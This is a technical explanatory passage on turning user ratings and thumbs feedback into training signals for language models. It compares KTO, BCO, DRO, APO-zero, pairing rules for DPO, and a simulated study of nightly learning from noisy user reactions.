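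KTO can't use the scale directly, but it can give some examples more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to use scores is to set a threshold and give extreme scores more weight. They do not test this in their main experiments, and they leave the design of losses based on scores to future work. The README of *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a code library first released with the KTO paper, has no ready-made rule for turning scores into binary labels. Users who want to do this have to write their own data loader, and the only labelling example uses a reward model to produce pairs.

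One simple weight is the distance from the cut:

```
weight = | score − cut |
```

With a cut at 3.5, threes and fours get a weight of 0.5, twos and fives get 1.5, and ones get 2.5. In the example, this lowers the threes' share of the total weight on the undesirable side from 60% to 28% and raises the ones' share from 17% to 39%. The model therefore learns more from answers people strongly disliked, and less from those they were indifferent to.

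This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and it assumes that extreme scores are more reliable, which may not be true. A mistaken one-star rating, like the one the eBay shoppers gave the bean seeds, would count five times as much as a mistaken 3. Dropping the middle scores carries a similar risk, because it leaves the extreme mistakes in place.

### What to do with silence

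If a product collects 10,000 ratings on a million responses, which is a normal rate, the other 990,000 responses have no rating. Developers can count these as bad, count them as neutral, or leave them out.

A team that has only positive reactions may count silence as bad, because a classifier that predicts hearts, like Meta's, also needs examples without a heart. The classifier then learns how likely an answer is to get a click, which is the share of users who are satisfied multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user clicks. Suppose a correct unit conversion satisfies 90% of users and 0.5% of those users click, so it gets a thumbs-up 0.45% of the time. If a joke satisfies 60% of users and 2% of those users click, it gets a thumbs-up 1.2% of the time. The classifier will rate the joke higher even though it satisfies fewer users, and a model trained on the classifier's scores will learn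 to give answers that make people click.

KTO and BCO have no neutral label, but a reward model can use one. Suppose it learns to predict +1 for a thumbs-up, 0 for silence and −1 for a thumbs-down. If a share *q* of users are satisfied, satisfied users click with probability *a* and dissatisfied ones with probability *b*, an answer's average score is

```
q·a − (1 − q)·b
```

If a thumbs-up scores 1, a thumbs-down scores −1 and silence scores 0, an answer that satisfies a fraction *q* of users has an average score below zero whenever *q* is less than b / (a + b), where a and b are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will click. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click as satisfied ones, an answer has to please more than 75% of users to score better than one that nobody rates. If they are ten times as likely, the threshold is about 91%. Counting silence as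 neutral therefore favours bland answers in any product where people mostly click to complain.

Leaving out unrated responses is the safest default because it avoids invented labels. It also shrinks the data from a million examples to 10,000, and the model learns the tastes of the few people who click. Some teams look for other evidence of what users thought of the unrated responses. Peng and colleagues, for example, recover positive signals that users gave only implicitly in what they typed next. Teams that use a program to interpret such signals also need a rule for those it can't interpret.

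### A reader that can abstain

Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines what happens when a model learns from users' reactions every night and the program that reads those reactions makes mistakes. In each of 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, a small Qwen3 model (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on these "lessons", as Kongsilp calls them, at night.

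Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a user asks for. Before training, the model scored 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks. When the judge had access to the true outcome of every purchase, the score reached 63 by day 14. When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose to 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Giving the model the user's reaction as well didn't prevent this decline, and five models that judged themselves with this extra information for a year ended with an average score of 5.

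Kongsilp instead used a separate model, with fixed weights, that rated each attempt from the user's reaction without seeing the result. The possible ratings were 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (partly wrong), 0 (wrong) and null (unclear). The scale had nothing between 80 and 20, so every rating was either good, bad or null. The model also returned null when its confidence was too low. The system trained on attempts rated 100 or 80, giving half weight to an 80. It tried the task again after a 20 or 0, and did no training on a null.

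Kongsilp built three versions of the reader:

| Reader | How it decided | Simulated user | Score on day 14, average of five lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | One question: how good was the result? | Plain | 39.7 |
| Version 2 | The same question, after training on harder examples | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Version 3 | First: is this a clear verdict on the result? If so, how good was it? | Realistic | 45.1 |

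The plain user stayed silent 20% of the time and otherwise used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. The realistic user could also be vague, settle for less or give up politely. In one case the model had bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. Version 2 scored this reaction 100, with a confidence of 0.92. Three of its five lives learned from such polite goodbyes on the first night. They fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

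On recorded reactions, version 3 of the reader mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. But it also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements of satisfaction instead of 70%. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had learned from a single polite give-up on the first night and scored 0. This was not an independent test of version 3, because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to one of the failures.

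Using a larger model to read the reactions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data for versions 2 and 3 also wrote some of the reactions, and it misclassified about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic ones as approval.

### How much damage a wrong lesson does

Kongsilp compared the share of failed attempts among the lessons with the score on day 14, across the 97 WebShop lives that learned at least once in their first 14 days. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the lives that learned from the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

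The first night is better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why early mistakes are so common. If a share *s* of attempts succeed, and the reader accepts a share *h* of the successes and *f* of the failures, then

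```
share of failures among lessons = (1 − s)·f / ( s·h + (1 − s)·f )
```

Suppose the reader accepts 40% of successes and only 3% of failures. If the model succeeds at 15% of its tasks, 30% of the accepted attempts it trains on are failures. If it succeeds at 80%, fewer than 2% are. The reader's error rates are the same in both cases, but a weak model gives it many more failures to misread. On the first night, the model also had at most six accepted attempts to train on, so one mistake could make up most of the training.

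Abstaining keeps failures out of the lessons, but it also makes lessons scarce. Kongsilp continued the version 3 lives to day 60, and the four that had done well fell to between 9 and 22, while models that learned from the true outcome stayed at about 62. Between 2% and 10% of the four models' lessons were failures, but these models had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for those that learned from the true outcome. Scarcity may not be the whole explanation, because some version 1 lives had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this directly by limiting a judge that knows the true outcome to two lessons a day.

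Some of the scarcity came from how version 3 treated silence. The simulated users were equally likely to say nothing after a good purchase and a bad one, so ignoring silence lost little information. But they moved on to a new request without comment only when the purchase was at least mostly right. Version 3 treated this as unclear, and so discarded a sign of success that was always correct in this simulation. Real users also move on when they have given up, so the same caution may be sensible in a product.

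Other features of the experiment limit what it shows about ratings. The users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the one in WebShop. The models were tiny by current standards. The training combined fine-tuning on accepted attempts with DPO on pairs of failed and successful tries. It did not use KTO, so a "no" directly made a response less probable only if a second try succeeded. The models also learned a narrow skill. They completed a purchase in 19% of the test tasks at first and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products they bought matched the requests no better. A model that collapsed had mostly stopped pressing the "Buy Now" button.

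### When the user can't see the outcome

In another set of lives, the models worked in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, who saw the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer said everything was perfect and thanked it. Version 3 of the reader gave this 100, with a confidence of 0.99.

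The customers' thanks were clear and sincere, so the reader understood them correctly. But 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customers had thanked the model for. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed fell from 23% to 4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter models and from 21% to 15% for the smaller ones. A thumbs-up from these customers would have had the same flaw, and no threshold could have corrected it, because the customers did not know that the tasks had failed.

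Lessons based on the true outcome had a different problem. About three quarters of them came from airline tasks, which the small models found easiest. The larger models improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but dropped from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which they never practised. Their overall score fell from 23% to 13%. These figures are rough because each condition had only three lives and the tests were small, and Kongsilp ran no τ²-bench lives without training for comparison. But the results suggest that any rule that keeps only clear successes risks drawing most of its training data from tasks the model already does well.

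## Training on single ratings without pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a rating covers only one, even after it is labeled desirable or undesirable. Most of the methods below replace the missing response with a baseline. They differ in where the baseline comes from and in how strongly responses far above or below it affect training.

### How KTO computes its loss

KTO processes rated responses in small batches. For each response, it calculates the implied reward h(x, y), as DPO does, and compares that reward with a reference point, z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything else the model might have written, so they define z₀ as the average implied reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt. This average is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

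Measuring this average would mean generating new responses at every step, which is slow. KTO estimates it by giving each prompt in the batch a response that belongs to a different prompt:

| Prompt | Rated response | Response used for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What color is the sky? | It is green. | Boil it for nine minutes. |
| How long does spaghetti take? | Boil it for nine minutes. | The capital is Lima. |
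| What is the capital of Peru? | The capital is Lima. | It is green. |

```
estimate of z₀ = max( 0, average of h over the mismatched pairs )
```

Pairing the responses with their own prompts would give a poor estimate, because rated responses are often unusually good or bad and so have extreme implied rewards. The mismatched pairs better reflect how far training has shifted the policy in general. KTO sets negative estimates to zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative, and uses the same estimate for every response in the batch.

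The label then determines the direction of the comparison:

```
value = λ_D · σ( β · (h − z₀) )     if the response is desirable
        λ_U · σ( β · (z₀ − h) )     if it is undesirable

KTO loss = λ − value
```

λ_D and λ_U are the class weights for desirable and undesirable responses, and λ in the last line is whichever of them applies. Both are 1 by default. β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off as the implied reward moves away from the reference point.

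The shape of the value function comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky amounts of money. In their model, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and each further dollar matters less. Losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. KTO keeps the reference point and the flattening, but replaces the original formula with σ because that formula made training numerically unstable. With both class weights at 1, KTO has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a formula for monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people perceive text, so KTO has to be justified by how well it works.

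Here are some values for a desirable response when β is 0.1, the reference point is 2 and the class weight is 1:

| Implied reward | Value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −48 | 0.007 | 0.00066 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.0245 |
| 52 | 0.993 | 0.00066 |

The slope, β · σ · (1 − σ), sets how strongly an update changes the probability of the response. It is largest at the reference point. At 52 the slope is less than 3% of what it is at 5, so the response has almost no further effect on training. Undesirable responses have the same slopes, but updates lower their probability instead of raising it.

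### Why raising every response gains nothing

Suppose the policy starts to favor a confident tone, and this adds 30 to the implied reward of every response in the batch, whether the response is paired with its own prompt or a mismatched one. The desirable response's implied reward rises from 5 to 35 and the reference point rises from 2 to 32, so the value stays at 0.574. If the reference point had stayed at 2, the value would have risen to 0.964, even though the policy had learned nothing about which responses people like. The policy has to raise the implied reward of the liked response by more than that of mismatched ones to gain value.

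The reference point z₀ works less directly than a penalty would, because training treats it as a fixed number during each update, so it produces no gradient that would lower it. Wherever the reference point is, a desirable label pushes a response's probability up and an undesirable label pushes it down. The reference point only affects how strongly they push. When it rises along with all the implied rewards, the responses stay on the steep part of the curve and continue to affect training. If liked and disliked responses are equally confident, the labels push confidence in opposite directions, which leaves the differences between the responses for the model to learn from.

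Developers can sometimes skip estimating z₀. If they have already fine-tuned the model on the same liked responses, z₀ quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting it to zero to save computation. A team with a finished chatbot and a month of new thumbs ratings would normally have to estimate it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. If this rate is too high, the implied rewards fall for both liked and disliked responses, when they should fall only for disliked ones.

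### Ratings that barely count

A liked response can reach an implied reward of −48 if other ratings have moved the policy away from it. For a 200-token response, the probability of each token only has to drop by about 21% on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the tiny slope at that point an advantage because the rating may be a mistake. Suppose one user accidentally gives a thumbs-up to an answer with invented references, while hundreds of others give such answers a thumbs-down. Once the policy has learned to avoid invented references, the accidental thumbs-up hardly affects it.

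KTO can also give little weight to a correct rating. If most users approve of a popular but mistaken answer to a physics question, the policy moves towards that answer and away from the right one. An expert's thumbs-up on the right answer then has as little effect as an accidental click. KTO can't distinguish the two because it uses only the label and the implied reward.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering β and training for longer when the model fails to learn from difficult examples. With β at 0.01, the response at −48 gets 94% as strong a push as the response at 5 does. But a mislabeled response at −48 would then get the same push.

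Protection against wrong ratings is also weak early in training. At the first step every implied reward is zero, so all ratings with the same weight push the policy equally hard. A wrong rating loses influence only after other ratings have moved the policy away from it.

### Choosing the class weights

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the class weights so that

```
1  ≤  ( λ_D · number desirable ) / ( λ_U · number undesirable )  ≤  1.5
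```

If fours and fives count as good, the 10,000 ratings from the previous section yield 7,000 desirable and 3,000 undesirable responses. If λ_D is 1, λ_U should be between 1.56 and 2.33. If the team drops the threes, only 1,200 undesirable responses remain and λ_U should be between 3.89 and 5.83, so each mistaken thumbs-down does more damage.

The weights also determine how popular a kind of answer must be before KTO makes it more probable. Suppose a share *p* of the ratings for one response are desirable, and write s for σ(β · (h − z₀)). The average loss is

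```
p · λ_D · (1 − s)  +  (1 − p) · λ_U · s
```

Raising the response's probability raises s, which lowers the loss only if p is greater than λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights, KTO makes the response more probable if more than half of its ratings are good. With λ_U between 1.56 and 2.33, the threshold rises to between 61% and 70%. Users seldom rate the same text twice, but the calculation also applies roughly to similar answers.

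At the lower end of the recommended range, where the two weighted counts are equal, the required share is the average approval rate in the data, here 70%, so KTO favors answers that do better than average. This helps when dissatisfied users click more often than satisfied ones for every kind of answer, because the average approval rate falls along with the rate for each kind, but not when the extra complaints concern only some kinds, such as irritating answers.

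The recommended range comes from experiments, and the best ratio varied by dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a weighted ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of three public datasets, but 1 to 1 was best on UltraFeedback. With balanced UltraFeedback data, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 45.4, even though 1.33 is within the range. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight when the priority is avoiding bad output, such as toxic text.

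### What happens when parts of KTO are removed

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested several variants of KTO on a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, training each for one pass through UltraFeedback. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the AlpacaEval 2 column gives the percentage of comparisons won.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
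| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. These drops are modest, as one would expect if the reference point only changes how strongly each response affects the model. They may also be partly due to chance. All the GSM8K scores are whole or half points, as they would be on a 200-question test, where 4 points would be eight questions.

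Changing the value function did much more harm. With a linear function, the push never weakens. The probability of a liked response can't rise above one, but the log-probability of a disliked response can fall without limit, and each drop lowers the loss further. This probably explains the collapse on BBH. With log σ, the push weakens for responses that the policy already handles well but stays strong for those it gets badly wrong, including mislabeled ones.

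However, standard KTO did worse on TyDi QA, a question-answering test in several languages. It scored 31.2, compared with 36.3 for the model before training and 36.6 for the version with log σ.

### Simpler baselines

The unpaired version of APO-zero, a loss from a family called Anchored Preference Optimization, always uses zero as its baseline:

```
unpaired APO-zero loss = 1 − σ( β · h )     if the response is desirable
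                         σ( β · h )         if it is undesirable
```

With equal class weights, this is KTO with z₀ set to zero, the third row of the table. It avoids the extra calculation on mismatched pairs, but it can no longer correct for a rise in all implied rewards. If the liked responses start with an implied reward of 5 and all implied rewards rise by 30, the slope for the liked responses falls from 0.0235 to 0.0028, and they almost stop affecting training before the policy has learned what distinguishes them from disliked ones.

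The average implied reward of the rated responses themselves is another baseline that takes little compute. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, used it for models that refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. Calculating the exact probability of a response from such a model takes too much compute, so they estimated it. Mismatched pairs would have required many more of these estimates. After training on UltraFeedback, the model won 62.3% of comparisons with the version from before this training, as judged by another language model.

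A batch average depends on the mix of labels. If liked responses have an average implied reward of 6 and disliked ones have an average of −4, the batch average is 3 when 70% of the responses are liked and 5 when 90% are. The baseline therefore moves closer to the average for the more common label, and in this example more of the liked responses fall below it.

### BCO and the link to DPO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived a loss for single ratings from DPO itself. They start from an inequality that holds for any two numbers *a* and *b*:

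```
−log σ(a + b)  <  −log σ(a) − log σ(b)
```

If *a* is β times the implied reward of the chosen response, and *b* is minus β times the implied reward of the rejected one, the left side is the DPO loss. The right side is the sum of two losses, each involving only one response, and is the binary cross-entropy of a classifier that uses β · h as its score for "liked". The DPO loss is always below this sum, so making the sum small also makes the DPO loss small. The responses don't have to come in pairs, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

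The sum can be much larger than the DPO loss. Suppose β · h is 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one. The policy ranks them correctly, and the DPO loss is only 0.13. But the classifier loss is 1.36, mostly because the rejected response has a positive score. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged and cuts the classifier loss to 0.63. Jung and colleagues call this the reward shift, and they prove that the midpoint between the two scores is the best number to subtract. With single ratings there are no pairs to take a midpoint of, so BCO uses the midpoint between two averages:

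```
δ = ½ · ( average β·h of liked responses + average β·h of disliked responses )

BCO loss = −log σ( β·h − δ )     if the response is desirable
           −log σ( δ − β·h )     if it is undesirable
```

The averages run over recent batches to keep δ steady. Unlike a single batch average, δ doesn't move towards the more common label. It can also go below zero, which KTO's reference point can't. Jung and colleagues argue that a baseline that stops at zero ends up too high, because the average implied reward of the reference model's responses has to fall as the policy moves away from that model.

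BCO gives surprising ratings much more weight than KTO does. With β at 0.1 and both baselines corresponding to an implied reward of 2, BCO pushes a liked response with an implied reward of −48 about 150 times as hard as KTO does. It also pushes that response more than twice as hard as it pushes a liked response with an implied reward of 5. A team that trusts its ratings may want this, since the model learns most from the answers it currently gets wrong, but if many of the ratings are accidental clicks, the model will learn most from those too.

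Experiments haven't settled which treatment is better. Replacing σ with log σ made KTO much worse in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, but BCO also uses log σ, and Jung and colleagues report that it beats KTO. In the first version of their paper, Jung and colleagues trained with KTO at a learning rate of 0.000001. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 0.000005 and call the learning rate KTO's most sensitive setting. Unsuitable settings may also have hurt their altered versions of KTO, which ran with settings meant for other losses.

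### When liked and disliked answers come from different prompts

BCO's derivation assumes that liked and disliked responses come from the same mixture of prompts, which often won't be true of users' ratings. Jung and colleagues counted GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers in UltraFeedback as liked only if they had the top helpfulness score. Conversational prompts had a fairly even mix of liked and disliked answers, but short question-answering tasks had very few liked ones. Much of the disliked data therefore came from one kind of prompt.

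The 2024 version of the paper corrects this by giving each disliked response a weight:

```
weight = P( thumbs-up | prompt ) / P( thumbs-down | prompt )
```

Suppose a product has 100 ratings on recipes, half of them thumbs-up, and 100 on tax questions, only 20 thumbs-up. Each of the 50 disliked recipe answers gets a weight of 1, and each of the 80 disliked tax answers gets a weight of 0.25. The disliked answers then have a total weight of 50 for recipes and 20 for tax, which matches the 50 and 20 liked answers. To estimate the probabilities, Jung and colleagues converted each prompt to numbers with a small text-embedding model and trained eight simple classifiers to predict its rating.

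They tested both corrections on StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, and measured how often its answers beat GPT-3.5-Turbo's:

| Training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss alone | 12.18% |
| With the reward shift | 13.75% |
| With prompt weights | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

The two corrections gained 1.57 and 2.66 points separately and 3.98 points together, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, though the paper describes the combination as a great improvement over either one alone. The prompt weights also depended on having several classifiers. With only one, the win rate was 14.60%. The percentages in the paper's text for that comparison differ considerably from those in its table, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

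The weighting has a drawback that these tests don't measure. In the example, thumbs-down ratings on the tax questions, which the model answers badly, lose three quarters of their weight. Jung and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to liked responses on such prompts instead. This did best when the rated answers came from Llama-2-7B-chat, but did worse than no correction when they came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 2025 revision of the paper defines BCO with the reward shift alone.

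### DRO and a baseline for each prompt

KTO's z₀ and BCO's δ are shared by many prompts, though the border between good and bad answers may be different for each one. DPO avoids this problem by subtracting, which removes the unknown term β · log Z(x). Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed learning that term. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network, V(x), alongside the policy:

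```
DRO loss = ½ · ( r − V(x) − β · h(x, y) )²
```

Here r is the rating, such as a score from 1 to 5, or 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. For the best policy, the expression in brackets is zero because V(x) equals β · log Z(x). In the earlier example of a prompt with two equally likely answers and β = 1, V(x) is 1.43 if the rewards are 2 and 0, and 11.43 if they are 12 and 10. The weaker answer has the correct implied reward of −1.43 in both cases.

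At the start of training, when h is zero, the best V(x) is the average rating of answers to the prompt. If 90% of people like the answers to an easy question, a thumbs-up pushes the response up by 0.1 and a thumbs-down pushes it down by 0.9. On a hard question with 30% approval, a thumbs-up pushes it up by 0.7 and a thumbs-down pushes it down by 0.3, so a success on the hard question counts for more. DRO also needs no threshold to separate good ratings from bad ones, since a rating of 4 can count as good on one prompt and disappointing on another.

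DRO also has a definite stopping point. Its gradient is zero when β · h equals r − V(x), and it reverses if the policy overshoots. KTO's gradient only shrinks, without reaching zero or reversing. But the gradient of a squared loss grows with the error, so a badly mistaken score can move DRO's policy a long way.

The main difficulty is that products usually have one rating per prompt. With a single example, V(x) could equal the rating while the policy stayed unchanged, and the loss would be zero. Richemond and colleagues prove that DRO has only one solution, but their proof requires data on every response the reference model might give. In practice, the second network has to estimate V(x) from similar prompts. Their experiments used UltraFeedback, where several responses share a prompt, so the problem was milder than it would be with a product's thumbs ratings.

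Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models, an older type of language model, and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge the answers. The version of DRO in these tests beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter one. They tried three values of β for KTO and chose the best, 5.0. This was also the largest, so a higher value might have worked better. KTO also received less information than DRO, because they reduced the scores to two labels, above or below each batch's average.

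In another test, which used shorter training runs with the smaller model, DRO had a win rate of 72.1% against the model before training when the baseline was a single value for the whole batch. Letting the value vary within the batch raised the win rate to 76.6%, but this required training a separate network for the baseline, V. When V and the policy shared a network, the win rate fell to 55.5%.

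### Fine-tuning only on approved responses

The simplest use of ratings is to discard the disliked responses and fine-tune on the liked ones. Suppose the current model wrote all the responses and gave two answers to a question equally often, and users liked the first 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The first answer then makes up 60% of the liked responses, so a model that learns this data perfectly will give it 60% of the time. This shift from 50% is safe but small, and repeating the process with new ratings would move the model further.

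The fine-tuning loss also pushes every liked response equally hard, however probable it already is. KTO behaves almost the same way when trained only on liked responses with a very small β, because σ then stays close to ½ and the slope is about β/4 everywhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where KTO, trained on liked responses alone with β at 0.01, averaged 29.6 over six tests, compared with 29.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. With β at 0.1, KTO averaged 31.1, but most of the gain came from GSM8K, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the other tests.

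Most of what KTO adds to fine-tuning must therefore come from the disliked responses. Developers can also use these with an ordinary fine-tuning loss. They put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each response during training, then ask the finished model for a good one. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this method, conditional fine-tuning, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It never did better than DPO and did significantly worse on models with 13 billion parameters or more.

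The KTO paper also tested an offline version of PPO that gives each liked response a reward of +1 and each disliked one −1. Training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches four times its original value, and stops lowering it once it falls to a quarter of that value. This limit prevents the runaway effect that ruined the linear version of KTO. The method roughly matched DPO on all but the largest model, though it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. So even crude labels can be useful if training limits how far each one can move the policy.

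### Labels for parts of a response

All these methods apply one label to a whole response, even if only one line is wrong. Programs allow finer labels because a developer can test each function separately. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to extend KTO.

Nechnech and colleagues had a language model rewrite known correct solutions as programs with several functions and write tests for each function. The model being trained then filled in the functions, eight times for each problem. To label a function, they put it into the correct program and ran its tests, so that mistakes elsewhere couldn't affect the result. They also ran the model's whole program to get an ordinary label. Functions without a valid test received no label.

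The training loss adds the two kinds of feedback:

```
loss = KTO loss for the program
       + ( sum of KTO losses for its labeled functions ) / ( number of functions )
```

Each function has its own implied reward, which covers only its own tokens. Suppose a program has four functions and fails because of a mistake in the last one. Ordinary KTO pushes all four down equally. The new loss pushes the faulty function down further and partly offsets the push on the other three. The offset is small because, early in training, with equal weights and the same β for both parts, the correct functions still get 75% of the downward push they get under ordinary KTO, while the faulty one gets 125%.

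A program's label can also disagree with the labels of its functions. The training set for Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had 11,397 programs and contained 1,194 conflicts in which a program passed its tests although one of its functions failed. Nechnech and colleagues found that keeping these conflicts worked better than hiding them. A user who ran such a program once and gave it a thumbs-up would have missed the faulty function too.

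They report that, for this model, function labels beat ordinary KTO by 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, a difficult programming test. The percentage appears to be relative. The model solved only 5.4% of the problems before training, so the gain over KTO is at most about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly one of the test's 148 problems. The improvement on LiveCodeBench, another difficult test, was 7.7% from a similarly low starting point.

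The source of the labels also mattered. When Nechnech and colleagues used a language model instead of tests to label the functions, it marked too many correct ones as faulty, and the trained model got worse. Most chatbot answers can't be checked with anything like a unit test, so finer labels for them would have to come from a language model or from users willing to mark the sentence they disliked.

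## Turning ratings into pairs, and how the two routes compare

To train with DPO, developers need a second response to pair with each rated one. If several responses to the same prompt have scores, developers can pair those. Otherwise, they have to use a response from another prompt or generate a new one.

### Two prompts with four scores each

Suppose annotators score four responses to each of two prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The responses to a request for a soup recipe get 9, 8, 8 and 3, and the responses to a question about tenancy law get 4, 3, 3 and 2. The table shows the pairs that different rules produce, with the chosen response first. The last row shows the labels for KTO or BCO if the threshold is 7.

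| Rule | Soup recipe: 9, 8, 8, 3 | Tenancy law: 4, 3, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 9 over 3 | 4 over 2 |
| Best against a random other | 9 over 8 (two times in three) or 9 over 3 | 4 over 3 (two times in three) or 4 over 2 |
| All untied pairs | Five pairs | Five pairs |
| All pairs at least 2 points apart | 9 over 3, and each 8 over 3 | 4 over 2 |
| Threshold of 7 | Three desirable, one undesirable | Four undesirable |

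The rules also differ in what they do to each response. At the first step of DPO, every pair pushes its chosen response up and its rejected response down, all equally hard. For the soup recipes, the pushes add up as follows:

| Rule | 9 | First 8 | Second 8 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best against a random other (average) | +1 | −⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ |
| All untied pairs | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
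| All pairs at least 2 points apart | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Threshold of 7, equal class weights | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Training on every untied pair makes each 8 win once and lose once, so the pushes on it cancel. Pairing the best response with a random other response pushes the 8s down as hard as it pushes down the 3, even though the 8s are good recipes. Requiring a gap of at least 2 points between the paired ratings pushes the 8s up, as the threshold does. These totals change after the first step because DPO then gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

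### Which pairs to keep

Pairing the best response with the worst is the rule least likely to get a pair the wrong way round, but it discards everything in between, which is half of the responses here. It also makes chance differences look real. If four responses are equally good but each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will still be about 2.1 points above the lowest on average. Real differences between the best and worst responses are mostly large and obvious, so the model learns to avoid bad soup recipes but not how a good one differs from an excellent one.

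Pairing the best response with a random other one gives more pairs that are close in quality than pairing it with the worst. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) that the developers of Zephyr, an open chat model from 2023, used the random method to turn UltraFeedback scores into training pairs. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 scored every response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Zephyr's developers ranked the responses by their average score and used one pair per prompt, which left half of the 256,000 responses unused.

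Averaging adds its own bias. A response that scores 10 on three criteria but 4 on truthfulness averages 8.5, so it beats a response that scores 8 on all four. DPO then trains the model to prefer the less truthful answer.

Keeping every pair above a minimum gap uses more of the responses and leaves out the least reliable pairs. With the same random errors as before, a response that is really 1 point better gets the lower score about 24% of the time, compared with about 8% for one that is 2 points better. But pairs that share a response also share any error in its score. All three soup pairs include the recipe that scored 3, so if that score was a mistake, all three pairs are wrong.

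The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of responses. Four responses give up to six pairs, and eight give up to 28, so a few prompts with many responses or widely spread scores can dominate training. A team can prevent this by giving each prompt the same total weight. Prompts that the model always answers well or always answers badly still produce no pairs, because their responses all have similar scores.

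When the scores come from an AI judge, a team can reduce errors by showing the judge both responses at once. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how much models sound like native speakers in 47 languages, AI judges scored responses more accurately when they saw them side by side than one at a time. Their accuracy in identifying the preferred response rose by up to 18.0%. Giving the judges worked examples for scoring single responses closed little of the gap.

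### When the winner is still a poor answer

The tenancy answers show a weakness in all the pairing rules. The chosen response scored only 4 out of 10, but DPO treats it the same as the recipe that scored 9, because DPO's loss doesn't include the scores. If the answer that scored 4 gives the wrong notice period and the one that scored 2 also invents a law, DPO trains the model to prefer an answer with the wrong notice period.

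With the threshold, none of the four counts as a good answer, but the labels don't show that one is better than the others. Training lowers the probability of all four, and that probability moves to answers that nobody rated, which could be better or worse.

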